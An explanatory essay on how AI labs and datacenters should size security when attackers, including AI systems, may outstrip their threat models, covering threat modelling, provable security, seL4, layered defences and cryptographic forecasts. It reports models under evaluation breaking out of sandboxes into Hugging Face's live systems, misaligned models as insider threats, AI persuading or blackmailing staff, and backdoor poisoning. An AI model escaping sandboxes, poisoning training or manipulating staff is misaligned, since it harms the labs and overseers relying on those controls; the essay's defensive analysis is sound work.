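# How much security AI laboratories and datacenters need when attackers may be more capable than planned for

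## What security is designed to resist, and how AI can exceed it

Computer security is the practice of keeping machines, and the information on them, under the control of the people entitled to use them. Security engineers distrust the word "secure" on its own because it doesn't specify the attacker, and a defense that stops one attacker may not stop a more capable one. *Some Thoughts on Threat Modelling* quotes a design document that promises to store a system's logs "in a secure manner", and asks, "Secure relative to what?" The promise depends on several assumptions: only the proper account can write to the log, the operating system's protections work as intended, and nobody has taken over an administrator's account. It does not cover an attacker who can break even one of these assumptions.

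Engineers write such assumptions down in a threat model. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises the people who design the internet's protocols, defines a threat model as a description of how much information, computing power and control of the system an attacker can use against a resource. A threat model lists the threats that count and has to rule others out because, as the guidelines explain, "nearly every security system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker". *SSL and TLS* gives the example of a safe, which protects confidential papers until somebody hides a camera in the office and photographs them each time their owner takes them out. Designers who try to cover every threat typically end in deadlock. The assumed attacker is the strongest attacker that designers do plan for.

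Bellovin's *Threat Models* begins by asking what you are trying to protect and against whom. *Schneider on Security* warns that designers who build defences before thinking about threats risk defending against the wrong adversary. Anderson's *Security Engineering* sorts potential attackers into government spies, criminals after money, researchers who hunt for flaws, and people with personal motives, such as stalkers. Most firms need to worry about only some of these. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models one choice an AI company might make. Its laboratory has hardware security keys, limits on how much data can leave staff devices, and a rule that several people must approve access to the most sensitive assets. Those measures should hold against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but they are not designed to stop states or sophisticated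 insiders. That choice isn't careless, provided that the attackers the design does cover stay as weak as the designers assumed.

### What a frontier laboratory has to protect

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate's judiciary committee that intruders and disloyal staff might take models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware from American AI companies. Security for these assets can fail in different ways.

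A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a thief can also run it without the filters and monitoring that its developer adds to the public service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the weights represent billions of dollars of research. But they are at least a discrete digital object, which a company can keep on a small number of guarded servers.

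Algorithmic know-how is harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of it can be picked up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It is also valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance.

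The last items on the list, training data and computing clusters, show why theft is only part of the problem. Security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to data and systems) and availability (keeping them running). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give an AI example of an attack on each: stealing weights, planting a hidden behaviour (a "backdoor") in a model, and knocking out a datacenter. They consider integrity the neglected aim. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so developers may be wrong to assume that a bigger training set dilutes a small contamination. Those models are small by current standards, and in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare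 and colleagues (2026) say it is still unsettled how feasible it is in practice to tamper with a developer's models.

Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about availability, since outages cost companies revenue and customers. But this commercial pressure leads companies to protect against the failures they expect. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged three Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. Amazon had planned for a fire or a power cut at a single site, so it built its sites in each region to back one another up. This is a form of defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one failure is not enough to defeat the system. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes took out two of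 the three backup zones in the Emirates at once, and the standard recovery plans broke down. Engineers call a single event that defeats several layers together a common-cause failure. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single event can defeat all of them, the figure may be close to one in ten, in which case the second and third layers add almost no protection.

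### Attackers outside and attackers inside

An AI attacker can start outside or inside a laboratory. An outside attacker is a tool used by a criminal group or an intelligence service, and it has to get in before it can take anything. Anthropic described an espionage campaign of this kind in November 2025. According to the summary in *BlueSTAR* (2026), an AI system did 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about thirty targets, and people intervened at only four to six points.

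Threat models often use an attacker's identity as a stand-in for skill, and tools like this make that less reliable. A plan that covers criminals but not states depends on a guess about what criminals can do. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect AI to turn rare expertise into a commodity and give average criminals an outsized advantage. If they are right, a laboratory that planned for criminals could face criminals with abilities it had expected only from states.

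An attack from inside the laboratory can come from a model that the laboratory is training, testing or using for its own work. Such a model is already past the outer defenses. A person in that position is an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists insider motives ranging from personal grievance to espionage for a foreign state. For models under test, developers rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it from reaching anything else. Sandboxes also rest on assumptions about the attacker, and in July 2026 models under evaluation broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

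Gekker and colleagues borrow the phrase "the hard parts of both" to describe how AI agents combine the risks of insiders and outsiders. Agents receive broad access to do their jobs, as employees do, but they can also act in numbers that overwhelm security methods that depend on human attention, as a crowd of outsiders can. Ordinary security practice doesn't anticipate this combination, because it assumes either many users with few privileges or a few trusted users with many. Unlike human insiders, however, AI agents have no body, so they need a person's help to plug in a storage device, follow someone through a locked door or read a password off a notebook.

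An outsider who influences a model already working inside the company can use that model's authorized access. "Inside" therefore describes where an attack starts and what access it starts with, whether the goal came from a spy, a flaw in training or an instruction that the model misread.

It is an open question whether the same defences can protect against both states and misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of rules for laboratories that face the most capable states, treats misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat. According to the draft, the protections against them overlap substantially with those against states, and measures specific to misaligned AI are left to later revisions. The overlap is plausible for measures such as limits on outgoing data. It is less obvious for access,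 because a laboratory tries to keep spies out but gives its own AI agents considerable access. In the modelled laboratory described above, coding agents can reach selected internal systems, and the deployed model's access can widen over time. Each new model also makes the agents more skilled, so the company could introduce a sophisticated insider, a threat its security design excludes, by upgrading its own software.

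### Four ways to be stronger than assumed

Describing attackers as "smarter than planned for" is too vague to guide a security budget. Adkins and colleagues divide the advantage AI gives attackers into speed, scale, scope and sophistication, and argue that an AI system has to excel at only one of these to be useful to an attacker. A slightly different division is better suited to deciding what to buy: finding unknown flaws, speed, the number of parallel attempts, and coordination. Each can in principle be quantified, and each undermines a different kind of defence.

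A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch is available to the software's users. A natural measure of an attacker's ability to find such flaws is how many it finds in a given piece of software for a given budget. Adkins and colleagues report that in August 2025, seven teams in a US government contest for automated systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. The contest was for defenders, but attackers can use the same skill. Bengio and colleagues note that a defender can find and patch a flaw before an attacker uses it. The threat to a laboratory therefore depends on the attacker's lead over the people who maintain its software, which a raw count of flaws does not measure.

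A fast enough attacker can defeat security that is working as planned. A watchman who passes a safe every twenty minutes is good protection against a burglar who needs an hour, but little protection against one who needs five minutes. Security depends on how long the attacker needs to reach the goal compared with how long the defender needs to notice and respond. Nobody yet has a good figure for this comparison, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) finds no common measure of attacking and defending tempo. Hugging Face reported that AI cut part of its investigation from days to hours, but that gain was in the defender's analysis and has no comparable human baseline.

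One person trying car doors along a street will find a few unlocked, but ten thousand people doing it on the same night will find nearly every unlocked car in the city. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and five thousand have a more than 99 per cent chance. However, an AI attacker's attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. Gekker and colleagues warn defenders against letting one AI agent approve another's actions, because agents with similar training tend to share blind spots. Copies of one attacking model presumably share blind spots too, so the five-thousandth copy may add much less than the formula implies.

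Pickpockets are more dangerous as a team than alone because they can coordinate, with one bumping into you while another takes your wallet. AI agents can coordinate with copies of themselves, and what one copy learns may be useful to all the others. The effect of this coordination is the hardest part to measure. A fair test would compare a group of agents that share their findings with the same number of agents that do not.

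Attackers need not improve on all four at once. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI had mainly accelerated or scaled existing methods of attack and had not created new ones. This suggests that speed and parallel attempts improved first. That judgement is ten months old, though, which is a long time in this field.

### A stronger attacker or an ordinary mistake

When an AI system gets into a place it should not have reached, it may have been more capable than the designers assumed, or the defender may have made an ordinary mistake. One way to tell which is to ask whether an attacker no stronger than the threat model allows would also have gotten in. If so, the defender made a mistake; if only a stronger attacker could have, the designers' assumption was wrong.

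The distinction determines where money should go. If an AI system breaks in through a careless configuration, that is weak evidence that the design itself needs to resist stronger attackers. Much of the risk comes from lapses of this kind. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through the defender's own weaknesses in staffing and procedure as highly feasible for every class of attacker on RAND's five-step scale, from amateurs to the most capable states. The ratings concern know-how in particular, where an indiscreet conversation matters more than it does for model weights. Even so, they suggest that some security spending is worthwhile however strong attackers turn out to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes another common gap, in which a company's public service is well engineered but the internal systems behind it are comparatively exposed. Thieves have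 already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

Some cases are hard to classify, such as the mass surveillance of the internet that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013. His leaks forced internet engineers to rewrite their threat model. In *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, Barnes, Schneier and colleagues (2015) described an idealised eavesdropper who could watch every message at every point along its path and pool the results with others. Before the leaks, they wrote, most people outside network security would have put such an attacker "on the border of paranoia". The real agencies could do more, yet their attacks relied largely on ordinary mistakes that engineers already knew about and had long tolerated. The engineers' assumption about scale was wrong, because hardly anyone had planned for an attacker who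 would exploit these flaws everywhere at once.

AI is likely to produce more cases of this mixed kind, because it lets attackers make many parallel attempts with little effort, so they are certain to find mistakes that nobody would have found before. Calling the result "human error" would be accurate, but it would miss that such mistakes had become more dangerous.

Companies look for both kinds of weakness with a red team, people or AI systems authorised to attack a system to test it. If the red team gets in, it has proved that a weakness exists, but if it fails, it has shown only that the system resists attackers about as good as itself. Gekker and colleagues note that people who can imitate the most capable states are scarce.

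### What to spend, on what, and when

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would take to protect a given asset against an attacker of a given strength. They leave each organisation to choose the asset and the attacker, and to weigh the asset's value against the cost of protecting it. If a laboratory knew which attacker it faced, it could use this exercise to set a security budget.

An AI company cannot be certain how strong attackers are today, and it is even less certain how strong they will become while a given defence is in service. Gekker and colleagues expect that threat models written now might become obsolete as AI advances. The heaviest protections, such as isolated buildings, vetted staff and verified supply chains, can take years to put in place, so a company that waits until a stronger attacker appears before ordering them will go without them in the meantime. Buying everything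 early is expensive and can also slow research, because the highest levels of protection would restrict researchers' travel, remote work and ordinary conversation with colleagues.

Different threats require different protections. Tighter secrecy around the weights doesn't help a datacenter under attack, nor does a higher wall protect against a model already working inside. The owner of a frontier laboratory or datacenter has to decide how much to spend, on which protections, and how early to commit, without knowing how strong the attacker will be.

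## Formal theory: which guarantees survive a cleverer attacker

Some protections hold however clever the attacker becomes, provided that the attacker stays within stated limits. Cryptographers and software engineers show this with a security proof, a mathematical argument that no attacker in a defined class can reach a defined goal. The proof covers everything an attacker in that class could do, including methods nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover attackers outside the class, just as a proof that a lock opens only to the right key doesn't rule out forcing it with a crowbar.

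Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into a description of the system, a definition of the attacker (its goal, access to the system and computing power), a set of assumptions, and the proof itself. Any of these four parts can contain mistakes. They prefer the word "argument" to "proof" because outsiders take "proof" to mean complete certainty.

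### Secrecy against unlimited computing power

The most generous assumption about an attacker's computing power is that it is unlimited. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* how secure a cipher is when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower" to study intercepted messages. He also assumed that the enemy knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key.

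He defined perfect secrecy as the condition that intercepting a message leaves the enemy's beliefs about its content unchanged, so P(*M* | *E*) = P(*M*) for every message *M* and every encrypted text *E*. Suppose a general will send either "yes" or "no", and only the general and the recipient know the result of a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, 0 means yes and 1 means no, and if it landed tails, the meanings swap. An enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about the answer, and no amount of computing helps, because the meaning of the 0 depends on a coin the enemy never saw.

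Perfect secrecy requires a long key. Any encrypted text must be able to decrypt to any possible message, and each decryption needs a different key, so there must be at least as many keys as possible messages. Encrypting a terabyte of model weights that can't be compressed would take a terabyte of random key. The key must also reach the recipient by a route the attacker can't intercept, and Shannon's example is a messenger. Better codebreaking doesn't help against this system, but an attacker who bribes the messenger can get the key and decrypt the weights.

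When the key is shorter than the message, an enemy with unlimited computing power can find it given enough encrypted text, because language is so repetitive that eventually only one key produces a sensible reading. Shannon put that point at about thirty letters for a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. His formula gives about 55 letters for English text encrypted with a 128-bit key. Almost all encryption in use has keys far shorter than the data it protects, so it relies on the enemy lacking the time to find the key.

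### Security against limited computing power

Computational security covers a smaller class of attackers, those who can carry out only a certain number of steps. Cryptographers measure it in bits. Under one of the definitions in *security strength*, from the US standards institute NIST, a system has *N* bits of security if breaking it takes 2^*N* operations. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 340 billion billion billion billion.

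Proofs of this kind are conditional. They show that anyone who could break the system within the allowed steps could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. If the problem is hard, nobody can break the system within that limit. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A cleverer attacker might therefore still break the system within the limit, but only by finding a better way to solve the underlying problem. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

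A numerical example shows the difference between a faster attacker and one with a better method. Suppose a machine tries a trillion keys per second against a 128-bit key.

| Attacker | Work, in steps of the original machine | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine, trying every key | 2^128 | 10 billion billion years |
| 1,000 times faster | 2^118 | 10 million billion years |
| Original speed, with a method that halves the exponent | 2^64 | 7 months |
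| 1,000 times faster, with the same method | 2^54 | 5 hours |

A thousandfold gain in speed is worth about 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. Matching the one new method takes more than six such gains in a row. If designers expect attackers to become a billion times faster while a system is in use, they can add 30 bits to the key, which usually takes few extra resources. They can't plan this way for a new method, because they don't know when it will come or how many bits it will remove.

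Two results in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) show how widely that number can vary. The same AI model found both, for roughly $100,000 each. One sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by 200 to 800 times, a loss of about 8 to 10 bits. The other cut the work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody has deployed yet, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a loss of 26 bits.

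A method that halves the exponent in theory can also help an attacker much less in practice. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* shows this for the best-known case, Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that needs only about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key. The steps have to run one after another, which would take a single machine hundreds of thousands of years. Splitting the search among 65,536 quantum computers reduces each machine's work by a factor of only 256, whereas splitting an ordinary search among as many ordinary computers reduces it by a factor of 65,536. Valsorda calculates that an attacker would need about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel to finish within ten years. A designer therefore needs to know both how much work an attack takes and whether attackers can divide it among many machines.

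A security proof that turns any successful attacker into a solver for a hard problem can guarantee less than it appears to, because the solver may be much slower than the attacker. If it is 2^40 times slower and the problem takes 2^128 steps to solve, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^88 steps. Koblitz and Menezes report that some of these gaps are large enough to make the guarantee meaningless at the key sizes people use.

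A security proof may not protect a real system that differs even slightly from the one it covers. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof for the method by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates. Lindell's proof covered a version that checked both coordinates, but the real devices checked only one. The attack didn't need much computing power or a breakthrough in mathematics, so a larger key would not have stopped it.

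### Attackers who control the network

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) divides the attacker's powers differently. Its attacker is a legitimate user of the network who can intercept any message and start a conversation with anyone, but can't break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of keys.

The model treats the attacker as a set of permitted operations. A protocol, meaning a fixed exchange of messages, is insecure if any sequence of those operations, of any length, reveals the secret. There are infinitely many sequences, so no tester could try them all. Dolev and Yao found exact conditions for security in one simple family of protocols, and an efficient algorithm that decides whether a protocol in another family is secure. One of their examples is insecure because it trusts the sender's name outside the encrypted part of a message, where anybody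 can change it. Putting the name inside the encrypted part makes the protocol secure.

This guarantee holds up well against some of the advantages AI gives attackers. An AI system that runs a million conversations at once, or coordinates thousands of copies of itself, gains nothing, because the model already allows any number of conversations and lets the attacker combine everything it learns. The model does not cover an AI that finds a flaw in the cipher or a bug in the program that carries out the protocol. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later narrowed the first of these gaps in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, which presents a library of cryptographic operations that engineers can analyse as if it were unbreakable, along with a real implementation that has its own security proof.

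### Verified software

A different kind of proof addresses bugs in programs. The best-known example is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which parts of memory. A kernel like this could serve as the base of a sandbox. Its developers have proved that it does only what its specification describes, and that it keeps programs from reading or changing data without permission. The proof in *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, not just a simplified model of them. If the proof's assumptions hold, even an AI that is better than any human at finding zero-days should find none in those lines that violate the proven properties.

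seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. The proof leaves out about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. It takes for granted that the hardware works as the model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. It also assumes that any device able to write directly to memory, bypassing the processor, is either absent or well behaved. That is a demanding condition in an AI datacenter, where accelerator chips and network cards routinely access memory in this way. The software that controls such devices needs verification too, or the kernel's proof no longer applies.

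The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the formal model of the machine includes every channel through which information could flow, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The proof doesn't cover side channels, which are leaks through a machine's physical behaviour, such as the time it takes to finish a task. One program might therefore still learn another's secrets by measuring delays. The proofs of integrity and correct behaviour don't need this assumption, so verified software of this kind gives a firmer guarantee against tampering than against leaks such as the theft of model weights.

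The developers consider the list a strength because users have to trust only a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Attackers can also read the list, and Koblitz and Menezes repeat Brian Snow's observation that adversaries can learn from a proof which attacks are not worth their effort. A laboratory that installs a verified kernel should use the list in the same way and move its testing budget to the hardware, the device software and the start-up code.

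### Layers that fail together

Because every guarantee has limits, engineers also rely on defence in depth, which works only as far as the layers fail for different reasons.

If three layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, 0.1 per cent of attacks get through all three, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause they all share, such as the theft of one administrator's password. That cause alone lets 1 per cent of attacks through all three layers. In the other 99 per cent, each layer still fails about 9 per cent of the time for its own reasons, which adds a little under 0.1 percentage points. The total is about 1.1 per cent, nearly eleven times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the total can't fall below 1 per cent.

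These figures suit faults and storms, which strike without regard to where a system is weak, but an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose there are 10,000 possible routes of attack and each of the three layers stops 9,000 of them. If the layers fail independently, about ten routes get through all three. An attacker who picks a route at random succeeds about one time in a thousand, but one who can work out which ten are open succeeds every time. With the shared cause, about 107 routes are open, and most of them run through the same weakness, so the attacker only needs to find that weakness.

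Engineers may multiply the three failure rates only if the layers fail independently. An attacker who searches for shared weaknesses is looking for ways to make them fail together. As attackers get better at searching, the 0.1 per cent figure becomes less reliable, even if nobody has changed the layers. Independence is therefore the most important assumption to check before an owner pays for another layer.

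Writing down the assumptions behind each defense makes it easier to check whether the defenses are independent. Two sandboxes from different suppliers may look independent even though both depend on the same processor being sound. A limit on outgoing data and a locked room have less in common, but one administrator may control both.

Layers can also interfere with one another. Dolev and Yao added another layer of encryption to the protocol they had shown to be secure, and the result was breakable. The new layer changed what honest users would decrypt and send back on request, which gave the attacker an opening. Every added layer changes the system, so a proof about the old system no longer applies.

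### The case for provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending mathematical guarantees to advanced AI and to the equipment it could use to do harm. The proposal starts from the fact that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. A proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, and the checker for one widely used proof language is only 300 lines long. People could therefore ask an untrusted AI to write a program and a proof that the program meets a safety specification. A small, trusted checker would examine the proof, and the hardware would run the program only if the proof passed.

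"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of AI. The argument is that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way. This holds for a finite model of a computer. But a proof can exist that nobody has found, and the real machine may behave in ways the model leaves out.

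Verifying seL4 took an enormous human effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such work fast and routine, and that part of their forecast has held up well. AI systems have since become strong at mathematics, and by July 2026 one of Anthropic's models had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. The effort of writing proofs is now a weaker objection than it was in 2023.

It is still hard to state the right theorem. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a computer-checked proof still depends on how the claim was worded, and that judging the wording often takes human experts. The seL4 project likewise warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider quite easy to write, would still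 let in a thief with a stolen password. They also mention that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for fifteen years; even a provably perfect lock would have opened for anyone who guessed that code.

Andrew Dickson objects more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, because that would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers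 reached the limit of their methods by simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Advocates of provable safety also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain listed pathogens, or a chip that works only in a permitted place. The reply is persuasive for laboratory security, where many useful properties are narrow. Proving that a program cannot read a certain region of memory requires no theory of human biology, and engineers have proved such a property for a real kernel, seL4. But the kernel still runs on physical hardware. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Laboratories have a more immediate version of this problem,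 because their chips can leak information through channels that the model of the hardware omits.

The two sides disagree less about weaker guarantees. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning artificial general intelligence unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. Dickson accepts that formal models can give rough estimates of failure rates but objects to treating those estimates as guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but does not think this can replace other work on AI safety.

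People are the hardest part to cover with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the staff of dangerous facilities. They would therefore take the most dangerous decisions away from small groups and build the rules into tamper-resistant hardware. The rules must be changeable as circumstances change, so their proposal allows for further rules for changing them, such as a vote, but an AI that can manipulate staff may also be able to manipulate voters.

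## The record of cryptography: planning for attackers who improve

Since the 1970s, cryptographers have tried to predict how strong future attackers will be. Many of their predictions included dates and numbers, so we can check how accurate they were.

### Two predictions from 1977

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced readers to RSA, an encryption system named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. Anyone who can split a certain large number into its two prime factors can read the messages RSA protects. The column offered $100 for decrypting a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, Atkins, Graff, Lenstra and Leyland announced that they had factored RSA-129 in about eight months, with some 600 volunteers and 1,600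 computers.

Faster computers explain only a small part of this error. The inventors' paper, published in February 1978, included a formula for the number of steps that a good factoring method needs. For a 129-digit number, it gives about 22,000 years at a million steps per second, nearly two trillion times less than the magazine's figure. Splitting the job among 1,600 machines reduces that to 14 years, and making each machine twenty times faster reduces it to about eight months. The volunteers used a newer method, but anyone could have made a reasonable forecast within months of the bad one by considering the best known method and not just a familiar one.

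The second prediction was much better. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that year that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005, 28 years after the warning and seven years after the demonstration.

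### What states knew first

Both of those predictions concerned attackers who used published methods. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for attacking ciphers, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained that his team had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the cipher to withstand it. The team kept quiet after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, because the NSA thought publication would help other countries. For about 16 years, then, a cryptographer who relied on the open literature would have underestimated the best attackers.

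Researchers found a second example in 2012, when they discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in the Middle East. The *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed it. Flame's makers could disguise it as a Microsoft update because one of the company's systems still relied on MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. The system was secure only if nobody could make two different files with the same fingerprint. Marc Stevens, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, analysed the forgery and concluded that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack on MD5.

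Even so, Microsoft didn't need to know about the secret variant to defend itself. Researchers had publicly broken MD5 in 2004, and in 2008 a team that included Stevens used the weakness to forge a certificate of the kind used to verify websites' identities. So an attacker with only public knowledge might have managed something similar. Flame is evidence that states were ahead of published science, but Microsoft had also kept using MD5 after experts had told everybody to replace it.

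Neither case shows how far ahead states are today, because outsiders don't hear about the leads that stay secret. They learned of one lead because a designer eventually explained it, and of the other because somebody caught the malware.

### Key lengths for future years

Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) turned forecasting into a procedure. They assumed that DES had been adequate for commercial use until 1982. From then on, they let the computing power that a dollar buys double every 18 months and attackers' budgets double every ten years. The first trend adds two thirds of a bit per year to the key a defender needs, and the second adds a tenth of a bit:

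*key length needed in year y* = 56 + 0.77 × (*y* − 1982)

For 2026 this gives about 90 bits. A 128-bit key should last until about 2076.

The formula also shows how much sooner a new attack makes a cipher inadequate. An attack that removes 10 bits of security from a 128-bit cipher makes it inadequate in about 2063 instead of 2076, which leaves plenty of time to react. An attack that halves the exponent leaves 64 bits, which by the formula stopped being adequate in about 1992.

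RSA needs much longer keys than symmetric ciphers because factoring is far quicker than trying every possible key. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that factoring methods would also keep improving, doubling in effectiveness every 18 months, and they recommended 1,369 bits for 2010 and 1,881 bits for 2020. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored by 2020 had 829 bits. The gap is partly deliberate, since they wanted keys to withstand attackers with more resources than academics have. But their method extrapolates from past progress, so it allows for steady improvement but not a sudden breakthrough.

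### When a migration is already late

A longer key helps only if its owner installs it in time. Michele Mosca, a specialist in quantum computing, summarised the problem in an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the years until attackers can break the old encryption. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

the migration is already late, because attackers can record encrypted data today and decrypt it later.

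Suppose a laboratory's research plans must stay secret for three years, migration takes four, and the attack will exist in five. Since 3 + 4 is two more than 5, the laboratory is two years late. Anyone who records what it sends in the last two years of the migration will be able to read it while it is still sensitive. Cutting the migration to 18 months solves the problem, because 3 + 1.5 is less than 5. If the laboratory also holds medical records that must stay private for 20 years, no migration is fast enough, and it would have had to start earlier.

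The calculation is different for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software. An attacker can't forge a signature until the attack exists, so *x* is usually zero and the owner only needs to finish migrating by then. Equipment with a permanently built-in key is an exception. NSA (2026) warned that the cryptography a device uses to check its own firmware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. For such a device, *y* is the time until the owner replaces the hardware. If the attack arrives in four years, a server bought today and kept for six would be vulnerable for its last two.

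Owners can look up how long their records must stay private and estimate how long a migration will take, but *z* is harder to estimate because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet or that someone has kept secret.

### AI and the factoring records

The factoring record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

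Factoring the 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit one, according to the standard formula for the best published method. That is a modest increase given six years of improvement in computers, which suggests that the old record lasted partly because few people were trying to beat it. AI reduced the engineering effort enough to make an attempt on spare machines worthwhile. A public record is therefore a minimum estimate of what attackers can do, and it can be far too low when experts are scarce or busy.

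By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now do this. That should not endanger anyone who followed official advice, since NIST had disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit keys after 2013. A 2,048-bit number, the size in common use, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the September record. At the pace of progress Lenstra and Verheul assumed, attackers would need about 24 years to close that gap. They might break such keys soon if they found a better factoring method, but not through better engineering alone.

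### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief about how hard 3-SAT puzzles can be. A 3-SAT puzzle has *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Computer scientists had believed for about 25 years that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially, as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI disproved this with a computer-checked proof that the exponent can grow more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model separately found the core of a similar result.

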